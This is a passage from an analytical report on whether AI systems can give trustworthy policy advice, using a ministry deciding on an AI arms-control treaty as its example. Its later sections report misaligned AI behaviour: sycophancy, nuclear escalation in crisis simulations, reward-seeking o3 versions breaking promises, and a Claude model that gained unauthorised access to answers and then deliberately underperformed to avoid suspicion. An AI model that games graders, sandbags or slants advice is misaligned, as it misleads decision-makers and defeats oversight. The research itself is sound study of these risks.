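| Training data | Large libraries of proofs, and software can generate more | A few dozen major arms-control agreements, often with secret negotiating records |
| Fields to combine | Often one or two | Law, chip engineering, intelligence, diplomacy, domestic politics |

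### Slow and ambiguous feedback

Developers improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever earned good scores. The score for code can come from running the program, but the score for a policy paper usually comes from a reader. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that someone can read a white paper, decide it's pretty good and press the thumbs-up button, which trains an AI to write white papers that people like. The score reflects the plan's chance of working only as far as the reader can judge it.

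Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when developers optimise research for human approval, the surviving errors are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, if a model's treaty memos each contain 20 errors and reviewers can spot 15 of them, training could remove all 15. The memos would be much better, but reviewers would find nothing wrong with them, so their feedback could never remove the other five.

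Real outcomes would be a less biased measure of advice than a reader's approval, but each one contains little information. Suppose good advice leads to a good result 60% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time, because luck and other people's choices matter so much. Someone who starts out 50% confident that an adviser is good should be only 60% confident after one success. Reaching 95% takes eight more successes than failures. A good adviser averages six successes and four failures in every ten decisions, so this would take about 40 comparable decisions, and no ministry negotiates that many comparable treaties.

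AI systems also need far more examples to learn from than people do. A comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out that developers can make up for this in games, mathematics and coding by supplying huge amounts of data, but that AI systems lag in philosophy and long-term strategy.

Even a clear outcome doesn't show what would have happened under a different choice. If a ministry signs an inspection agreement and nobody finds a secret training run for five years, the inspections may have deterred cheating, the rival may never have wanted to cheat, or it may have hidden its chips well. The advice to sign deserves a very different grade in each case.

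### Disagreement among experts

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. Most science has no single number to improve, but experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue about the work, because no decisive test is available when they need the answer. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these fields.

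Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on the tests available, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its predictions. By the same standard, finding out how large a hidden data centre must be before satellites can see it is ordinary science. How the rival's government will treat the agreement in 2035 is also a question of fact, but the ministry can't check the answer before signing.

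When experts disagree, it is unclear which answers AI training should reward. If half the graders want their country to stay ahead in AI and half think the race is the main danger, averaging their marks favours memos that neither group objects to, which may not be right. Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true, so developers could reward careful argument instead. But this could produce equally strong arguments for and against a policy, leaving a minister no closer to a decision.

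Experts can also agree on something false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the substance through which most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled. They abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. An AI trained on physicists' approval in 1880 would have learned to write convincingly about the aether. Physicists could correct this mistake because they could keep testing their ideas, but a badly designed AI treaty might do damage before anyone could revise it.

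### Knowledge that isn't in the files

Officials could give a ministry's secret documents to an AI on a secure system, but some of what the ministry knows has never been written down. For example, a negotiator may know that one of her counterparts says "we'll study it" when he means no, or that the cabinet rejected a similar treaty four years ago because two ministers had quarrelled. If the minutes give cost as the reason for the rejection, an AI that relies on them will recommend a cheaper treaty, even though cost wasn't the real reason.

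AI companies have a milder version of this problem. Africa reports that Anthropic, which was trying to have AI do as much of its staff's work as possible, found that the main remaining obstacles were missing context and missing tools. It responded by putting more of its work into shared documents. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra worried that AI might stay bad at grant-making because the training data contains so little of that work. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests going further than Anthropic and recording researchers' internal discussions for later systems to learn from. That seems worth trying, although officials may be less frank when they know they are being recorded.

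### Rivals who respond to the analysis

A theorem stays true after people learn how to prove it. A strategy may stop working once a rival works out what it is.

Testing policies on past data can select the worse one when a rival adapts to the policy chosen. Say inspectors can visit one of two suspect sites each month, and records show that the rival has kept its hidden chips at the northern site 80% of the time. An AI trained on those records would learn to send the inspectors north every month, which would have caught 80% of past violations. Once the rival notices the pattern, it moves everything south and the inspectors catch nothing. Choosing the site by coin toss would catch half of all violations wherever the rival hides its chips, but a test on the records would rank it below always going north. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique.

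A rival government could more easily predict a ministry's strategy if both governments used the same commercial model, because the rival could describe the ministry's situation to the model and ask for advice. Forecasts can also change what they predict. If delegations trust a forecast that talks will probably fail, they may stop making concessions. Forethought thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before this became a serious problem, which leaves time to work out how to handle it.

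### Concepts that no longer fit

A treaty limit on the compute used in a single training run made sense when most of the compute that made a model dangerous went into one long run. Developers can now shift much of it to later stages, so the size of that run is a poorer guide to danger. An AI can search a definition of "training run" for loopholes, but deciding what to limit instead is harder. The treaty could cap a developer's total compute, what its models can do, or how fast they improve. Each cap would allow things that another forbids, so choosing among them requires a view of what the treaty is for.

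Africa calls this kind of work formalisation, turning a vague concern into a precise, answerable question. Three of the five research programmes he considered were stuck at this stage. He thought AI could suggest 20 ways to formalise a concern, but people would still have to judge which one captured what worried them. In March 2026, he expected AI to roughly double the speed of this work, with no larger jump for at least 18 months. He suspected that deciding which research directions matter would be the last thing AI automated.

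Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues argue for deferring research, but a similar concern led them to make an exception for foundational questions. If AI learns to work within existing concepts before it learns to develop new ones, thousands of AI researchers could spend the ministry's five weeks perfecting a training-run limit that no longer matters.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, similarly argues in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* that a person's success in research is some evidence of strategic skill, but far from enough. After his talks, audiences ask him how AI will affect the world and, he thinks, take his answers much too seriously. Experiments expose many of a researcher's technical mistakes, whereas someone with a bad theory of how governments will behave may never see enough evidence to give it up. Strategy also depends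 on knowledge that nobody selects researchers for, such as the politics around AI development and how much companies would pay for safety.

Nanda's point about people only partly supports Africa's forecast about AI. The lack of feedback affects both, but AI has an advantage in breadth, since a model's training covers chip-making, treaty law and elections, and few researchers know all three. Africa's evidence is also limited. He called the measurements on formalisation thin, and his evidence on strategic judgement was mostly that companies weren't claiming to have automated it. He may have been too cautious about mathematics, where he expected automation to lag behind machine-learning experiments by six to twelve months. By his own figures, the best model's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. But mathematical answers are easier to check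 than strategic judgements, so his caution about judgement may still prove right.

### The case that strategy is easier than it looks

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for analysing decisions, thinks people exaggerate these obstacles. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he argues that developers could already build systems capable of sophisticated strategic analysis. He tried to list the tasks this work involves, beyond the forecasting and online research that AI was already starting to do, and all of them looked feasible to him as software projects.

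He also thinks AI could outperform human strategists. He says most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and got their jobs by being good at many other things. The writers and forecasters his community trusts most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, so inside knowledge may matter less than officials suppose. As for feedback, he points out that AI has improved at writing simple, well-documented, maintainable code, even though automatic tests measure those qualities poorly.

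Later evidence partly supports him. AI systems have caught up with skilled people on many short-term forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes human foresight as notoriously limited, and University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI beat humans at a task close to business strategy. Csaszar, a researcher quoted there, cautions that the experiment covered only one setting. He adds that nobody knows who the best strategists are, so AI has no one to beat in strategy the way computers had Garry Kasparov in chess.

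Gooen's comparison is fair for the ministry, because its alternative to AI is six overworked analysts rather than an ideal strategist. His analogy with code is less convincing. Programmers soon learn which habits are bad because messy code causes trouble within weeks, when someone tries to change it, whereas a messy treaty may cause no trouble for a decade.

Splitting strategy into parts also means having to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still need difficult judgement, and that uncertainties in different pieces of research are often related. Starting from even odds, ten independent memos that each favoured signing by four to one would together give odds of about a million to one (4^10). But if all ten rely on the same estimate of how many chips are missing, the true odds may be little better than four to one. Someone who sees all the work has to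 notice what the memos share, which may be less obvious than a single number.

### Substitutes for real feedback

If real outcomes come too late or reveal too little, developers need something else to score.

Forecasting is the easiest substitute, because forecasts can be scored against what happens without anyone judging the writing. But a good forecaster may still be a poor strategist. An AI might correctly estimate that a rival has a 3% chance of accepting inspections on the current terms. A strategist's job is to find terms that raise the chance to 40%, and forecasting scores don't measure that skill.

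Developers can also test AI on past decisions. Carlsmith suggests using events after a model's training data ends or, at much greater expense, training separate models only on older material. Such a model could advise a 1965 government on nuclear weapons without knowing what happened next. This works well for testing predictions, but we only know the results of the choice that was made. If the government signed a treaty and the model had advised against it, nobody could check whether refusing would have gone better. Models trained only on old documents might also be too weak for developers to learn much about current models by testing them.

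Gooen made a more unusual proposal in replies to readers of his essay. After an AI recommends a strategy, everyone would agree that the most trusted AI available in ten years will grade it. Forecasting systems would predict that grade, and the prediction would serve as feedback now. The later AI would have much more information about what happened, and forecasters would have no reason to predict a higher grade for polish that wouldn't affect the later AI's judgment.

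However, the forecasters would have no track record of predicting ten-year grades, so the ministry couldn't tell whether to believe them. The later AI would still have to guess what the rejected options would have led to, and if it had a bias, good forecasters would predict the bias too. The method could also favour reckless strategies, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to do the grading. For example, a reckless strategy might have a 30% chance of catastrophe and a grade of 90 otherwise, while a safe strategy would get a grade of 80. Forecasters who consider only the futures in which a grade exists will rate the reckless strategy higher. Counting a missing grade as zero corrects this by lowering the reckless strategy's average to 63, but the parties would have to agree on that rule at the start.

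Gooen and Carlsmith also suggest several cheaper tests.

| Test | What the AI does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert prediction | Predicts what particular experts would conclude after long discussion | It copies the experts' mistakes and can't settle their disagreements |
| Strategy games | Plays games such as *Civilization* | The rules never change, and everyone knows what counts as winning |
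| Simulated societies | Recommends a policy, which researchers then try out in a simulation | The AI learns how the simulation behaves, including its errors |
| Planted mistakes | Helps people find subtle flaws that someone has added to an argument | It covers only the mistakes that people thought of adding |
| Consistency checks | Answers related questions, which researchers compare | Consistent answers can all be wrong |

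Some questions have no answer key. AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, as Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. A minister may face such a question too, for example when deciding how to weigh a small risk of human extinction against large benefits for people alive today.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, discusses two ways to train AI for such questions. The first relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AIs until the AIs were somewhat better at philosophy than the humans, those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. This fails if, above some level, graders can no longer recognise work better than their own, or if equally skilled reasoners can end up with different moral views. Small errors by the initial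 graders could also grow with each generation, a danger that Forethought raises about using AI judges in general.

Under the second plan, from Carl Shulman, developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would see which AI did best on mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers to questions nobody can check. But the best way to reason about physics may not work best for deciding what a country owes its neighbours, and an AI that reasons flawlessly from bad moral starting points could still reach wrong answers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

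Shulman's plan and the forecasting scores both depend on skill at checkable tasks carrying over to the tasks that matter. Bowkis and colleagues point out that measuring this directly requires judging performance on the tasks that matter, which is what researchers couldn't do in the first place. Carlsmith offers a partial solution, in which researchers train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still grade, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems they can't grade. The ministry could check whether training on three-month forecasts improves one-year forecasts, and then make a cautious guess about ten-year ones, though that guess would be least reliable if AI transformed the world within the ten years.

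### Whether AI researchers could fill the gap

Cotra's reply to most of these worries is that crunch time, by definition, begins when AI is very good at AI research. She told 80,000 Hours that people could direct some of that research towards the missing skills, such as moral philosophy, by training models further and building better software around them. An effort that isn't worthwhile today might become so with much more research capacity.

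AI researchers could probably supply the skills that AI lacks because nobody has done the work. An AI treaty adviser, for example, may need a searchable archive of agreements, access to the right files and months of tedious adjustment, and AI researchers could supply much of that. Forethought also expects automated research to improve forecasting tools, because events will show which changes helped.

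AI's missing skills are harder to fix when nobody can tell good work from bad. Forethought argues that as AI reduces the time and money needed for the rest of the research, human judgement takes up a disproportionate share of both. Suppose an AI treaty adviser takes a year to build, with nine months of engineering and experiments and three months of experts judging its drafts. If AI does the engineering and experiments 100 times faster, they take about three days, but the experts still need three months, so the whole project gets only about four times faster. Replacing the experts with AI judges would save more time, but someone would have to establish that those judges are good.

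Carlsmith thinks AI researchers could also help with that by running huge numbers of experiments on evaluation. For example, two AIs could argue opposite sides of a question with a known answer, while researchers measured how often a judge who didn't initially know the answer got it right. The most successful methods could then help people evaluate conceptual work. He doesn't consider this circular, since people can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, including at conceptual work, without major conceptual advances.

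Companies that want AI scientists also have a commercial reason to improve AI's conceptual thinking, because ordinary science requires it. Carlsmith agreed with this in a reply to a reader, but the most important limit he sees is that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than ordinary science, so methods developed for biology might not be enough for it. Companies may also automate AI research first and other fields much later, when little of the intelligence explosion is left. Good judgement might appear only in far more powerful systems, which would be more likely to work against their users.

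Some people would rather AI didn't become good at strategy too quickly. A reader of Gooen's essay feared that strategic ability might be the last thing AI needs before it can take over the world. Gooen replied that he expects AI to improve at different parts of strategy over a long period, with each improvement having limited effects.

A funder could test Cotra's reply on a small scale before crunch time. It could give today's AI agents a fixed budget to improve a model's policy advice, using grades from one panel of experts. A second panel with different politics would then grade the model on new topics. If only the first panel saw an improvement, the agents would have taught the model to please that panel. If both did, that would be some evidence that AI research skill can produce better advice, although the two panels might share blind spots.

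## How could AI advice mislead the people who rely on it?

Suppose the minister reads in the two-page brief that inspectors would find any hidden site with a thousand chips within a month, and this is false. The mistake could have at least five causes, which need different remedies. For example, more computing power might remove an honest error, but it would only make a misaligned system's arguments more persuasive.

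| Route | How the false claim gets into the brief | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The AI overestimates what satellites can see and explains its estimate fluently | Observed in experiments and in real government work |
| Sycophancy | The minister seems to favour signing, so the AI plays down the doubts | Observed in ordinary use, inferred for ministers |
| Systematic leaning | The AI tends to favour agreements like this one, whoever asks | Observed in simulations, with unknown effects on real decisions |
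| Influence by the developer or operator | Someone has trained or instructed the AI to favour signing | Observed in experiments on the public, inferred for governments |
| Deliberate distortion | The AI is misaligned and would gain from weak inspections | Inferred from deception on other tasks |

### Honest errors that people accept

A language model can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, whereas an analyst who doesn't understand satellites will often write a vague paragraph about them, which gives readers a reason to doubt it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, and that a model writes about every subject in the same voice, so people who can't check the advice independently have little basis for judging it.

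In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI gives bad advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and a good record did not make an AI more persuasive.

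The ministry's situation is much closer to the version without feedback, because it may wait ten years to learn whether a treaty worked. Its analysts also know far more about their subject than the participants knew about these puzzles. In a trial run, people choosing between two answers were right only 47% of the time.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The ministry's analysts could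 also come to trust wrong answers if the AI answers easy questions well in its first week.

Relying on an imperfect adviser can still improve accuracy on average. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult a chatbot about puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to be either right or confidently wrong. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, people gain on average if the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. That helps someone with hundreds of small questions, but the ministry is deciding on one treaty, and a single wrong estimate about detection could ruin it. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong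 answer.

Having something at stake reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in one of these experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* covers a separate experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16% in that experiment, still well below the 27% that people managed without AI. Officials have much more at stake than the people in these experiments, but nobody can tell them immediately whether the advice they followed was right.

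Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help. However, in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, although it can't show how they would have responded to a serious error.

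### Sycophancy

A model trained to produce answers that people rate highly can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, if raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering.

In the ministry's case, the foreign minister might ask why signing would make the country safer, while the defence minister asks what could go wrong. Each gets a well-argued memo in which every sentence may be true, and they arrive at cabinet more confident and disagreeing more. A good human official might have told either of them that the question was loaded. The same model can also flatter the whole cabinet, whereas a human flatterer usually serves one minister.

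Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in their experiments. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying difficult thinking resisted persuasion best. Both findings are correlations, so flattery may not have caused the success. It is also unclear how far the flattery result applies to ministers, who are more used to flattery than most people.

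### Leanings in crisis simulations

A model's advice may favour certain choices or countries no matter who is asking. Researchers now commonly use simulated nuclear crises to look for such biases.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

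GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Still, a ministry with five weeks to decide should want to know whether its own AI adviser becomes more aggressive under a deadline.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's. In their game, AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war came only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, while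 Payne's chose from a menu. If the goal explains the different results, a ministry that asks how to win a negotiation may get more aggressive advice than one that asks what it should do.

The largest recent test comes from a think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and the company Scale AI, which announced it on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which state the model was advising, and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended threats much more often. The combined rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across models, it was 31% when they advised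 North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

Some of these differences may be sensible, because states have different military doctrines. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers. The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

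How far the language models in these experiments escalate depends heavily on the model, the goal, the deadline and the country, and sometimes changes when someone asks again. The experiments therefore don't show that language models have a fixed tendency to escalate. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, so the exact rates in those studies are a poor guide to how the system a ministry would use today would behave.

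Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement, which is closer to the ministry's own decision. GLM declined in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE cooperated in 59% and GPT in 56%. A ministry's choice of supplier could therefore affect the advice it gets on whether to sign. Making the models pick from listed options probably exaggerates the difference, though. When the researchers let models reject those options on a small sample of these questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

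Current models can also have leanings. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, November 2026) describes an informal test in which a model leading a country at war could save 1,000 of its civilians only by killing 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. One person's test with a single scenario is limited evidence, but the ministry could easily run a similar check by swapping the country names in its own questions.

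When an AI model acts as a simulation's game master, a consistent error affects every run, and it does more damage if the same model also plays the rival. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that the model then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulation. If it underrates the rival's willingness to compromise, it may have the rival reject an offer and then rule that the talks have collapsed. Matlin argues that no such wargame should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

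People may also resist an AI's leanings less than a colleague's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. The effect may be weaker for officials discussing a treaty, since they have stronger reasons to argue.

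It is less clear whether a model's leaning persuades people when nobody has told the model to argue for it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable persuasive effect from models' natural political slant, but a clear effect when researchers told the models to take a side. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversations, found that people's opinions shifted even without such instructions.

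### Influence by whoever controls the adviser

The company that trains a model can shape its views, and whoever deploys it can add instructions that users never see. A treaty limiting training runs would give the company a motive to slant the model's advice, because the limit would restrict its business. A foreign government with power over the company might have its own motive.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and people rated the version that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies.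 But whoever controls a system could leave out that instruction, and an AI that follows it can still write a misleading policy memo using only accurate facts.

AI systems are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three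 times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A minister who reads only two pages would therefore be less exposed to this effect than analysts who question the system for five weeks.

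A field experiment suggests that hidden persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez et al. conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

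The ministry falls somewhere between the two. Any persuasion by its adviser would be hidden, but the treaty would come up in every conversation, and the analysts would ask for the AI's arguments. They would also know the subject well, which might protect them somewhat. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. But any effect could last until the decision. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

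Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world, since campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models but nobody can point to the effects. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass manipulation, but it is weaker evidence about a supplier that needs to influence only six analysts, because success on that scale would not show up in election results or opinion polls.

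### Distortion by a misaligned adviser

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin thought alignment was the worst job to give an AI that might be misaligned, while Cotra thought a misaligned AI would have as much reason to do policy and defence work badly. If it might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon, it would not want them to have good defences against one. It would also have a reason to undermine tools that help people think clearly, because they might then realise it is misaligned.

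Wiblin said that people who think alignment is extremely hard would distrust anything the AI proposed, while those who think it is fairly easy would trust the AI and use it on everything else. Cotra agreed that the plan becomes easier if you aren't worried about alignment, but said the usual version starts with people who don't know whether they can trust their AI systems.

Cotra's argument is convincing about motives, and the ministry's treaty is a particularly clear case because it would limit the training and monitoring of AI systems. But the risk varies between policy questions. A misaligned AI would have little to gain from distorting advice on fishing quotas, unless it wanted to weaken the government generally. When it does have a motive, policy advice may be easier to distort than technical research, because nobody can run an experiment to expose a bad treaty clause.

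Sabotage could also look like a lack of skill. Cotra said it was plausible that misaligned systems would deliberately help only with making AI more capable, and not with safety or defence, though she didn't think this was the most likely way for the companies' plan to fail. People already expect AI to be better at AI research than at policy, so they might not suspect sabotage.

The best recent evidence about hidden motives comes from experiments on reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does whatever it predicts its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training, will reward. It is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

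Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and papers, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
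2. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could either keep a promise to its supervisor or break the promise to finish the job.

A model that followed its developers would break the promise more often when it believed the leadership cared most about finishing. The late version of o3 did the opposite, breaking the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's influence had grown during training. Højmark and colleagues had also tested their method, using questions about coding style, on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party.

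These were unreleased versions of an older model doing coding tasks, so the percentages don't apply to the ministry's adviser. But the same motive would be troubling in policy work. If an adviser's reward depended on readers' approval, a reward-seeking adviser would write whatever looked best to them, much like a sycophantic one. Højmark and colleagues add that when no grader is present, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intended.

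They also collect signs of such behaviour in newer models. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers on a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further once the crisis turned nuclear. The game allowed bluffing, so this shows that Claude can mislead an opponent, not that it would mislead users.

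Nobody in these experiments caught an AI slanting policy advice to serve its own ends. The reasons to expect it are Cotra's argument about motives and the deception that researchers have seen on other tasks.

### The same error in many governments

When 20 governments negotiate a treaty with their own human staff, they make different mistakes, and one delegation often notices what the others missed. Suppose each has a 10% chance of overlooking a dangerous loophole. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 overlook it is 0.1^20, which is effectively zero. If all 20 accept the answer of a single model that also has a 10% chance of overlooking it, the chance is 10%. On average, two governments overlook the loophole in either case, but with a shared model either all 20 overlook it or none do.

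If the governments split between two models with independent errors, the chance that they all miss the loophole falls to 1%, and with three models it falls to 0.1%. The number of independent advisers therefore matters much more than the number of governments. The same reasoning applies to the other routes, because a company that slanted one widely used model, or a misaligned system behind it, could influence every government that relied on it.

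Models from different developers are only partly independent, since they may learn from similar data in similar ways. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models. In the crisis scenarios, 27 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. Seven of the eight models, from American and Chinese developers, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea. Such agreement could mean that the models are right or that they share a mistake, and we can't tell which from the benchmark because it has no human answers to compare.

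Asking one model the same question a thousand times won't solve this, because every run has the same biases. A second opinion from another developer's model is more useful, especially on questions where the two have often disagreed.

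## How can advice be checked by people who could not have produced it?

Nobody at the ministry could have worked out how long inspectors need to find a hidden site with a thousand chips, so the false figure of one month easily got into the brief. The analysts can still check it, just as a patient who can't read a scan can show it to a second doctor, ask how the first doctor's earlier diagnoses turned out, or look up the study the doctor cited. The times in this table are rough guesses for a ministry that already has access to several AI systems.

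| Check | What it mainly catches | Time needed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace claims to their sources | Invented or misread evidence | Minutes to an hour per claim | True claims that leave out important facts |
| Score forecasts | Overconfidence | Minutes each, then weeks or months of waiting | Questions unlike the real decision |
| Test on past decisions | Poor judgement on whole problems | Several weeks, in advance | A model that already knows the outcome |
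| Change irrelevant details | Sycophancy, bias for or against a country | An afternoon | A slant that stays the same however one asks |
| Compare developers' systems | Errors and slants peculiar to one system | A day, or longer if they disagree | Errors the systems share |
| Have systems argue opposite sides | Weak arguments, missing objections | An hour or two per question | A debater that exploits the judge's weaknesses |
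| Inspect internal activity | Hidden motives, unspoken suspicion of a test | Seconds per answer, once someone has built the tool | Honest errors, misleading readings |

### Sources, forecasts and past decisions

An analyst who opens the source behind the one-month figure might find that it is about sites with around 10,000 chips, ten times the size in the brief. This check takes ten minutes and no knowledge of satellites. It takes longer if the source cites a second report that cites a third, but any claim that appears in several memos is worth tracing to its origin, because the memos may all rely on one old estimate.

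Tracing a brief's sources won't show what the adviser left out. To look for omissions, an analyst can ask another system, without showing it the brief, for the best evidence on each side of the same question, and then check whether the brief is missing anything important.

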